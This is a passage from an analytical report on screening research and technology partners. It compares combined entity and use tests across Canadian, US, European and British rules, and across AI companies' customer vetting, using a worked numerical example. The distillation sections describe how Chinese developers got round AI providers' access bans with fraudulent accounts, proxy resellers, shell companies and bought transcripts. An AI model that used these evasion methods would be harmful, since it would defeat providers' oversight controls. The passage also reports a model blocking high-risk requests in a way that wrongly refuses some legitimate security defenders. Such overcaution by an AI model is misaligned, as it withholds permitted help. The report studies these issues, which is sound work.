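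STRAC has even less of a record. The Canadian government planned to publish the policy's first-year results in late autumn 2025, but in May 2026 its page of annual reports still ended with 2023–24. The funders had not begun checking researchers' signed forms by June 2025, according to the University of British Columbia's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report*. False statements on the forms can lead to research misconduct cases. The Secretariat on Responsible Conduct of Research's *Report on Responsible Conduct of Research Files* lists three confirmed cases of misrepresentation and two breaches of agency policy for the year to March 2026, but does not identify which, if any, concerned STRAC.

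The conference report suggests that some researchers assumed any partnership with a listed institution would cost them federal funding, however harmless the subject. Others avoided Chinese partners altogether, or would not hire graduates of listed universities, although STRAC ignores past ties. The report is based on the organisers' handwritten notes of anonymous remarks, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is. The main attraction of combined tests is that they allow most work with a suspect partner, and much of that benefit disappears if cautious professors read a rule with two conditions as if it had one.

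Provincial rules add to the confusion. Alberta paused all new partnerships with entities linked to the Chinese government in 2021 and began to allow some low-risk ones only in 2023. An expert panel cited in Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence* complained that differing approaches across the country create extra administrative work for researchers. Universities must also pay for the checking. The University of Calgary's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report* records that university staff compiled reports on 852 entities in one year.

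### The American rule on remote computing

The United States has applied a combined test to computing power. Until recently its export rules largely covered chips but not remote access to them. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that since November 2023 chip exporters have needed a licence to supply subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever those subsidiaries are. A Chinese company's branch in Malaysia, for example, couldn't buy advanced chips without a licence, but it could rent time on the same chips in a nearby data centre.

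The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Supplying computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos each user sees, does not trigger the requirement.

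The rule tests the partner by its address. Unlike the suspended Affiliates Rule, it does not require anyone to add up shareholdings to see whether they reach 50 per cent. The volume of computing and the recommender exemption are rough tests of use. The volume threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

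Volume can indicate purpose because some jobs need far more computing than others. BIS is worried about advanced AI models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and training one takes thousands of chips. If the crop-drone company were Chinese, it could train its plant detector on a few dozen. The rule would cover the data centre of a Chinese AI developer that wanted 5,000 chips to train a new language model, but not that of a Chinese online shop that used 5,000 to recommend shoes. It also would not cover a French developer that trained the same language model, because this part of the rule does not apply to French companies.

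BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so a data centre that meets all the conditions may still get its chips. The combined test determines which transactions officials review, whereas in Canada STRAC's two conditions decide the outcome.

BIS expected some operators to adjust their arrangements, so a data centre that starts supplying Chinese companies with significant computing power after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", sites that share work as a single system. A customer could apparently still rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. The firm considers how the combined total is calculated an important point for companies to raise before the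 comment period ends in January.

The recommender exemption depends on the customer's word more than the rest of the rule does, because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending products to training a language model. An operator can usually find out where a customer's parent company is, and it knows how many chips it has rented out, but it has a much harder time seeing from outside what the chips are calculating.

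The same rule also restricts exports by destination. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. A supplier therefore has to apply for a licence to send the chips to a Malaysian university, even if the university wants them for weather forecasting.

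An earlier rule, published in January in the Federal Register (2026), combines the tests differently. Applicants for the chip licences it covers must satisfy the controls on end users and end uses, and the recipient must screen its own customers rigorously. Applicants must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. An applicant must meet all these conditions to get a licence, whereas the November rule requires a licence only when all its conditions hold.

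### Europe and Britain

The Council of the European Union adopted a recommendation on research security in May 2024. It encourages funders and universities to consider the research field, the partner organisation and the partner's country together, and to keep any precautions in proportion to the risk. Its approach is similar to that of Canada's partnership guidelines. The recommendation does not blacklist anybody, and it is not binding on member states, so each government decides how far to follow it.

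Britain screens individuals through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Many foreign students and researchers need clearance from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to work in subjects that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. Applicants describe their planned research and who will pay for it, so officials can judge the person and the project together. Nationality decides who has to apply, and citizens of the United States, the EU and several other allied countries are exempt. An American who works part-time for a Chinese defence university would therefore not need clearance, while a Chinese student with no such connection would. STRAC instead screens researchers by where they work, regardless of nationality.

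### A thousand invented projects

How a rule combines its two tests can matter more than how accurate either test is. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 proposed projects would do harm. An entity test flags 60 per cent of the harmful projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, while a use test flags 70 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

If officials refuse any project that fails either test, a harmful project gets through only when both tests miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent, so the rule stops about 9 of the 10 harmful projects. A harmless project gets through only if it passes both tests. The chance of that is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, so the rule also stops the other 14.5 per cent, about 144 of the 990 harmless projects. If officials refuse only projects that fail both tests, they stop 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, of the harmful projects and 0.10 ×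 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful projects stopped (of 10) | Harmless projects stopped (of 990) | Harmless stopped per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity test alone | 6 | 99 | 16.5 |
| Use test alone | 7 | about 50 | about 7 |
| Refuse on either test | about 9 | about 144 | about 16 |
| Refuse only on both | about 4 | about 5 | about 1 |

Refusing only projects that fail both tests lets through most of the harmful ones, though it looks efficient. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful project. Using the use test alone instead blocks about 16 more harmless projects for each additional harmful one it stops. Moving from the use test alone to refusing projects that fail either test blocks about 52 more harmless projects for each additional harmful one. A government that considers one harmful project as bad as losing 10 harmless ones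 should therefore refuse only projects that fail both tests. At 30 it should use the use test alone, and at 100 it should refuse projects that fail either. The entity test alone is never the best choice here, but only because the invented figures have it stopping fewer harmful projects and blocking more harmless ones than the use test.

When harmful projects are more common, stricter rules cause fewer false alarms for each extra harmful project they catch. If 100 of the 1,000 projects were harmful, switching from the use test alone to refusing any project that fails either test would add fewer than five false alarms for each extra harmful project caught.

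Requiring a project to fail both tests also saves work, because officials can run the easier test first. The entity test would flag about 105 of the 1,000 projects, and a specialist would need to study only those. AI companies similarly check who a customer is before allowing fuller access to their models.

All of this assumes that the two tests err independently, so that a harmful project that passes the entity test is no more likely than any other harmful project to pass the use test. That is doubtful when someone is trying to deceive the screeners, because the same preparation can defeat both tests. A defence university might set up a company with respectable shareholders, hire a chief scientist with no listed post, and submit a well-written proposal about crop disease.

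Suppose three of the 10 harmful projects come from partners this well prepared, and both tests miss all three. If each test keeps the same overall success rate, the entity test must catch six of the other seven and the use test all seven. Refusing projects that either test flags then stops seven harmful projects instead of about nine. The use test alone also stops seven, with far fewer false alarms. Refusing only projects that both tests flag stops six instead of about four, because the tests now tend to catch the same projects. If the deception is new, and the tests do no better than before on the other seven, both rules get worse, with the first stopping about six harmful projects and the second about three.

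The two tests can also wrongly fail the same harmless projects. A university with a strong robotics department may also do defence work, and its harmless robotics projects could fail both tests. If every harmless project that failed the use test also failed the entity test, a rule that blocks only projects failing both would block about 50 harmless projects instead of 5 and lose much of its advantage.

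A rule that blocks a collaboration only when both the partner and the project fail their tests is easier to evade, because the partner has to get past only one test. In the Canadian case, the chief scientist could resign from the defence university on paper, or the laboratory could describe its new detector as an application of an old one. If failing either test were enough to block the collaboration, the partner would have to do both.

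Officials can make the two tests more independent by using different evidence for each, for instance by checking ownership in official registers and judging use by examining the model itself. Canada's risk assessment form makes the tests less independent because the applicant answers both halves, sometimes after consulting the partner. Agency staff check the answers against public sources. In the pilot, about 35 per cent of applicants reported "no risk" on questions about a partner's affiliations, government influence and criminal history where NSERC's staff could only answer "unsure".

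## How AI companies decide whom to serve and for what

AI companies face the same choice as governments and universities, but they usually settle it in private contracts. They have far more customers than a funding agency has applicants, so most of their checks have to be quick.

### Rules about who the customer is

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, stopped serving companies that are more than 50 per cent owned by firms headquartered in regions where it does not sell, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, Anthropic's terms already restricted customers there, but Chinese firms had kept using Claude through subsidiaries abroad, notably in Singapore. The new rule applies wherever the subsidiary is, counts indirect ownership, and covers customers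 who use Claude through another company's cloud service.

Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel these firms to help their intelligence agencies. It also feared that the firms would build military tools with Claude or distill it to improve their own models.

The rule is broader than the US government's suspended Affiliates Rule, which counts only stakes held by listed parties. If a Chinese toy maker is on no American list, its Singapore subsidiary could buy American goods under the Affiliates Rule but could not buy Claude.

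An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that blocking sales to Chinese firms would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic said it was then earning at a rate of $5 billion a year, so the loss would have been a few per cent of its revenue. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, and the company also stood to gain from the rule, because distillation by a Chinese rival threatens its sales as well as American security. The Decoder doubted that the rule would change much inside China, where firms can use strong domestic models.

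The Decoder described Anthropic as the first major American AI company to make such a change. At the time, OpenAI and Google mainly restricted access by country, and neither offered its models in mainland China. But when OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic to its own service in mid-2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, through data centres outside China. Anthropic's clause on cloud services closes this gap between what a developer and its reseller allow.

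In April 2025 OpenAI also introduced identity verification for organisations that use its models through its API. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) called this simpler than Microsoft's system and noted that it verified the organisation but not each user. OpenAI's current terms for its cybersecurity programme forbid helping sanctioned entities, and the programme isn't available in every region.

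Governments can impose blunter rules on the same companies. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government lifted the order about three weeks later.

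Anthropic's decision to deny access to everyone suggests that it had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities. A company that sells to millions of people usually knows little about them beyond an email address and a payment card. To enforce a nationality rule, it would have to collect passports from all of them, and it still would not know what they wanted the model for.

### Uses that companies refuse to everyone

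Every large AI company also has a usage policy, which limits what any customer may do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists activities forbidden even to security professionals whom the company has vetted, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a website or network until it stops working), extortion and election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, though this rule will catch only attackers who reveal their intent.

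OpenAI bans "cyber abuse", which covers unauthorised access, theft of passwords and the spread of destructive software. It extends the ban to dual-use activities if the customer has malicious intent or lacks authorisation. Authorisation is a more useful test here than it is for weapons, because breaking into a bank's network is legitimate if the bank has hired someone to find weaknesses, and an AI company can ask to see the contract.

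Companies build some of these limits into the product. Claude Fable 5 blocks responses in high-risk areas of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and passes the request to an older model, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. This method screens use one request at a time. It treats a hospital's security team and a criminal gang alike when they type the same words, so it wrongly blocks some of the people who most need help with security.

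Governments can sometimes negotiate exceptions. In June 2024 Anthropic said it had written contractual exceptions for selected agencies, letting them use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Other companies loosened their general rules instead. OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military use from its policy in January 2024 but still forbade customers to develop weapons, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Companies can tighten or loosen a usage policy much faster than Congress can change an export law.

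OpenAI's cybersecurity terms for governments let approved users do defensive work only, and ban offensive operations, phishing and sabotage. Contractors may use the access only to support the approved government work, not for their own corporate security. A defence ministry that passed every identity check would still break the terms if it used the model to enter another country's network.

### Proving both identity and purpose

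For the strongest cyber and biology capabilities, companies have moved to a combined test. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the underlying model is the same as that of Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. The public version has safeguards that limit its performance in risky areas, so Anthropic's vetting decides which safeguards a customer gets.

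Anthropic and OpenAI both sort their cybersecurity customers into tiers:

| Tier | Work it supports | Who can apply | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking for weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus stricter security and proof of professional testing |
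| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a need the lower tier does not meet |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals | Identity, intended use, account security |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Approved businesses | Closer review; the newest cyber model needs separate approval |

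The identity check in these programmes differs from the ownership test. Anthropic asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and for evidence from sources it can check independently, such as an industry register. This shows that the customer exists and does security work, but a name and registration number do little to identify its shareholders.

A small testing firm that applies for Red Team Access without one of the industry's usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference with the confidential parts blacked out. A criminal who wants to attack somebody next week could not produce all this in time, but an intelligence service could if it planned ahead and set up a front company.

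Individuals may apply only for the lowest tiers. The passport and selfie they provide are poor evidence of what they plan to do. They are more useful as a deterrent, because someone who has shown a passport is easier to trace after an attack. The company is also less likely to readmit that person by accident under another name.

Biology access links the check on the applicant more closely to the check on the purpose. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". A plant-science institute that wants to study a wheat virus would fit. If the same institute asked about airborne spread of human influenza, it would need to give a better explanation. Approved customers may use the access only for the activities in their application, and must report misuse within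 24 hours. For GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-sciences model, OpenAI's *Request access* also asks for clear public benefit and a named person accountable for safety. A subscription alone does not give access.

Customers who pass screening can gain a lot. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to requests about advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent of the requests. The general model completed 2 per cent under Daybreak Blue and 1.5 per cent without any special access. OpenAI wrote the test, which measures willingness to respond, not how much damage the answers could do. Still, the reviewers' decision to approve an applicant for the Red tier is evidently important.

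The hypothetical crop-drone company would never meet these reviewers. Writing an image detector is ordinary programming, so the company could buy access to a public model if it met the rules on location and ownership. The usage policy would forbid it from developing a weapon, but nobody would ask about the chief scientist's second post or what the drones would look for. Under tiered access, AI companies closely examine use in the two fields where they think their models are most dangerous, and leave other military uses to general terms.

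The process is fast compared with government review. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. But the companies owe applicants little explanation, and both reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion. OpenAI tells people who fail its verification that support staff cannot override the decision or describe the checks behind it. It also disclosed that a technical fault in verification had led it to remove some people's access and ask them to reapply.

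OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Like Canada's funders, it relies partly on what applicants say about themselves. Applicants vouch for their answers, and a false answer breaches the contract. The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if somebody misuses the customer's access. That gives an established security firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose.

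The companies' access rules serve their commercial interests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way to control the most capable cyber models while still selling them, which gives the companies power over which defenders get an advantage. Anthropic also has a security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Outside firms can apply to build restricted products on the programme, but Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly. There is a good safety reason for this, since those customers would not have been vetted, but it also spares Anthropic some competition. OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee access, which keeps its sales contracts at least formally separate from its reviews.

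### Microsoft's conditions in Abu Dhabi and Beijing

A company that invests in a partner can change it instead of only accepting or refusing it. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Members of Congress had worried about G42's links with China, and that January the chairman of the House committee on China had asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42.

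Microsoft and G42 gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible use. The New York Times reported that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. A month later, Microsoft president Brad Smith told Reuters that the arrangements would include checks on who was using Microsoft's technology and would stop Chinese firms from using it to train AI models. He said Microsoft could enforce its rights through arbitration in London.

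Removing Chinese equipment addresses G42's affiliations, while the ban on training models for Chinese firms addresses the risk that computing power will be diverted. Neither condition would stop the Emirati state from misusing the technology itself, so Microsoft would have to rely on the promises about responsible use to prevent that. Microsoft did not publish the agreement, so outsiders mostly have to depend on its account of how strong those promises are, and it had a large cloud business to win in the Gulf. Its board seat should give it a better view of G42 than an exporter has of a customer, but with $1.5 billion invested, it has reasons to avoid a public quarrel.

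Microsoft restricted both what its research laboratory in Beijing could study and whom it could work with. The laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, opened in 1998 and became one of the most influential in AI. In 2019 the Financial Times drew attention to three papers that the laboratory's staff had written with researchers affiliated with a Chinese military university. By January 2024, according to The New York Times, Microsoft did not let the laboratory work on quantum computing, facial recognition or synthetic images, sound and video. Microsoft also refused to hire or work with students and researchers from universities affiliated with the Chinese military.

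Microsoft's rule was stricter than Canada's two-condition rule for sensitive grants, because either a forbidden topic or a forbidden affiliation was enough to block work. Microsoft could tolerate the extra false alarms because a scientist there who wanted to work on faces could study something else, and the company could do the forbidden work in another country.

The topic list still allowed much research that a military might want. In 2015 the laboratory's researchers developed ResNet, a neural network design that became a standard part of object detectors, and published it for anyone to use. The crop-drone project also needs object detection. Refusing applicants from military universities would have kept some people from learning how to do such work, but the design would still have been public. Smith defended keeping the laboratory open, arguing that engagement with the world remained vital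 alongside controls. Microsoft also benefited from the researchers, so its judgement of the risk was not disinterested.

### A trusted customer and two disputed uses

The Pentagon would pass almost any American test of who a customer is, and it already used Claude when its dispute with Anthropic began. In early 2026 it wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to give up its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI made it possible to assemble scattered, legally obtained data into detailed pictures of people's lives.

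Pentagon officials said they had no plans to do either, but objected to a supplier deciding how the armed forces could use a lawful tool. That is a serious argument, because elected officials answer to voters for military decisions and Anthropic's managers do not. But a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its own judgement on uses the law does not yet address, including some the government may later declare lawful. Anthropic had commercial reasons on both sides, since refusing could lose it defence contracts but win it goodwill among staff and customers.

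The Pentagon could have bought another company's model, and OpenAI almost immediately announced an agreement for classified work that it said included protections on the same subjects. But the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using a tool for screening companies in a disagreement about how a model could be used. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

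Two courts then reached opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a commentary on the ruling, Popular AI (2026) explains that the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but could not order other agencies to cut ties or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

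On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts by two votes to one. The ruling concerned a different legal power, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the court held allowed the defence secretary to exclude Anthropic at once on urgent national security grounds (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse expected the full court to take the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

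Judge Lin's distinction is useful for screening generally. If one side refuses a transaction because of its terms, the two can still deal on other things, whereas an entity designation also affects the company's unrelated business. The government's own conduct shows how poorly the label fitted. US officials work with Anthropic to review every application for its most powerful cyber tier, so they have been helping the company judge which customers to trust while the Pentagon treats the company itself as a risk.

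### Money from the Gulf

AI companies have been less strict about who may invest in them than about who may buy from them. Anthropic declined Saudi money in 2024, citing national security. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and that Anthropic was not thrilled about it, but argued that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. He thought it would be much harder to stay among the leading developers without the region's capital. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September, the same month the company barred majority-Chinese-owned customers.

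The two policies do not formally conflict. The Gulf states are not among the regions where Anthropic refuses to sell, and a minority shareholder would pass a 50 per cent test in any case. The direction of the transfer also matters, since a customer receives the model's abilities while an investor mainly supplies cash. Amodei drew this distinction in the message. He opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf because they would put the technology within reach of authoritarian governments, but he accepted purely financial investment.

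But Anthropic justified its customer rule by what authoritarian governments can make companies do, and a government doesn't have to compel a sovereign wealth fund, because it owns the fund. Investors can also have influence without a majority stake. Amodei conceded that they can gain soft power from a company's hope that they will invest in later rounds. A company that applied its customer test to investors would have to ask whether the fund received any technical information, a board seat, or a promise of future computing power or access. Those terms are in shareholder agreements, which private companies rarely publish.

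OpenAI's ties to the region are closer. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company co-founded by G42, invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and later backed Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. OpenAI presented its international programme as a way for countries to build on "democratic AI", although the Emirates are a federation of monarchies, and said that it was working with the US government. It is harder to argue here that the investor only supplies cash, because computing power will be located in its home country. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. Microsoft had asked for conditions before it invested in G42, but OpenAI announced no comparable ones when it took money from MGX.

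## Can ownership and funding be traced?

MGX's stake in OpenAI is public, so critics know what to object to. Entity screening is harder when a partner hides its backers. Cases in chips, universities and AI are well documented, but only because somebody found the hidden party, and nobody knows how many other cases there are.

### Huawei's dies

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 blocked it from getting chips made with American technology, as Fortune (2024) recounts. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had been making Huawei's chips, stopped taking new orders from it. But in 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating) made by TSMC. According to PhoneArena, TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. TSMC matched the die to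 a design it had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and suspended shipments to Sophgo.

According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. If the Reuters account is right, TSMC knew its customer's name and had the designs, but did not know who the dies were for. The arrangement can't have lasted more than about four years, because Huawei could order from TSMC directly until 2020.

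Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. In April 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. Export law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales, so a fine of that size would imply at least $500 million of unlawful sales. According to TechSpot, TSMC apparently made the sales inadvertently.

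A search of ownership records might have helped if Sophgo was one of the "Huawei shell companies" to which CSIS attributes the orders, since a thorough search can sometimes find who owns a shell. But if Sophgo was an independent firm that lent its name, Huawei would not have appeared in its share register, and the Affiliates Rule would not have covered it at any ownership threshold. The die itself exposed the link, after Huawei already had it.

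Even when officials already suspect a company, confirming who is behind its purchases takes time. According to the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips, for possible export violations in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises that June, the month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed.

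### A research prize and missing gifts

From 2022, Huawei alone funded a research competition run by the Optica Foundation, the charitable arm of an American optics society. The competition awarded $1 million a year, 20 times as much as the foundation's next-largest annual cash prize. According to Mobile World Live, the foundation's website listed 11 awards without mentioning Huawei in any of them. Bloomberg revealed the arrangement in May 2024. According to its report, as carried by Fortune (2024), applicants thought the money was the foundation's own, and university officials and one of the competition's judges had not known that Huawei was paying.

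Harvard and the University of Southern California both restrict work with Huawei, but scientists from both won Huawei money, according to Quartz's *Huawei is secretly funding U.S. research despite being blacklisted, report says*. The universities' rules could not work because the donor they saw was the Optica Foundation in Washington. Huawei said the funding was not secret and called the accusation "absurd". Quantum Zeitgeist's *Huawei Secretly Funds US Research, Awarding Millions Through Optica Foundation* points out that the funding probably broke no American regulation, and no evidence has emerged that Huawei received unpublished results in return. The case is better evidence that a funder can hide than that the hiding did harm.

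Universities sometimes hide who funds them. In 2019 the Education Department investigated whether universities were reporting large foreign gifts and contracts as Section 117 requires. It found more than $6.5 billion that they had not reported, including over $1 billion from donors whose names they had withheld, according to ACTA, an advocacy group for university trustees and alumni. ACTA also says a Senate subcommittee found that up to 70 per cent of all American institutions had failed to comply, but the subcommittee was looking at universities that had received large payments for Confucius Institutes, so the figure is not a national rate.

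Officials can solve much of this problem by enforcing the law, because universities already know who paid them. Reporting has increased. The U.S. Department of Education counted more than 8,300 foreign gifts and contracts for 2025, worth over $5.2 billion. But the Washington Examiner's *Education Department to require universities to disclose identities of foreign donors* reports that most donors' names were still not public when the department announced a change of policy in 2026, so outsiders could do little with such totals. In July the department said it would name 92 funders that appear on US government lists and tie their payments to particular universities (Federal Student Aid's *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026) gives the schedule).

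Stricter reporting by universities would not have exposed Huawei's prize money, because the universities did not know about it. The Optica Foundation did, so a rule requiring American charities to name the foreign sponsors of research awards would probably have exposed it. A rule that reached Sophgo would be much harder to write, because the people who knew where its designs came from were in China.

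### Customers who were not who they said they were

Anthropic's ban on majority-Chinese-owned customers relies on customers giving their own names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. They reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access and open new accounts when Anthropic bans old ones. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

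Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies by studying internet addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and MiniMax's activity fitted its published plans for new models. An ownership database would have been of little use because the accounts were in the names of invented people.

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered seven Chinese developers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the peak, these operators sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, far more than most people would type. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting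 its Claude models* (2026).

Two of the other cases are harder for entity screening to handle. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose its parent. Checking that company's ownership would have worked only if the check had found the real owner. SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which a barred firm can do without becoming a customer.

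Other developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI told the House committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). In a disclosure quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models through intermediaries that masked where the requests came from. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025.

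Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Google's systems recognised it in real time. Google blamed companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, without naming a barred firm, and noted that people can make them with legitimate access. Knowing exactly who owned these customers would not have stopped the ones that no rule excluded.

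In September 2026 a joint advisory from three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI 2026) supported the general accusation. It named six firms and dated the activity to at least late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic named anyone publicly. The exact counts are less certain than the activity itself. SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours stronger protection of American technology, still cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such counts are the companies' own allegations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject and uses the findings to argue for tighter chip controls.

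### Control without a majority

Even a screener who can see every shareholder may misjudge who controls a company. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said that the arrangement was needed to license its Chinese services and does not affect TikTok. Any ownership threshold would miss a stake that small, but a director can learn a good deal about a company and may have some influence over it.

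A company can have a Communist Party committee even if the state owns none of its shares. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and company law requires firms to provide what it needs to operate. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. Its role in private companies varies, and outsiders often cannot tell what it does. Almost every large Chinese company has a committee, so having one does little to show which companies would pass technology to the army.

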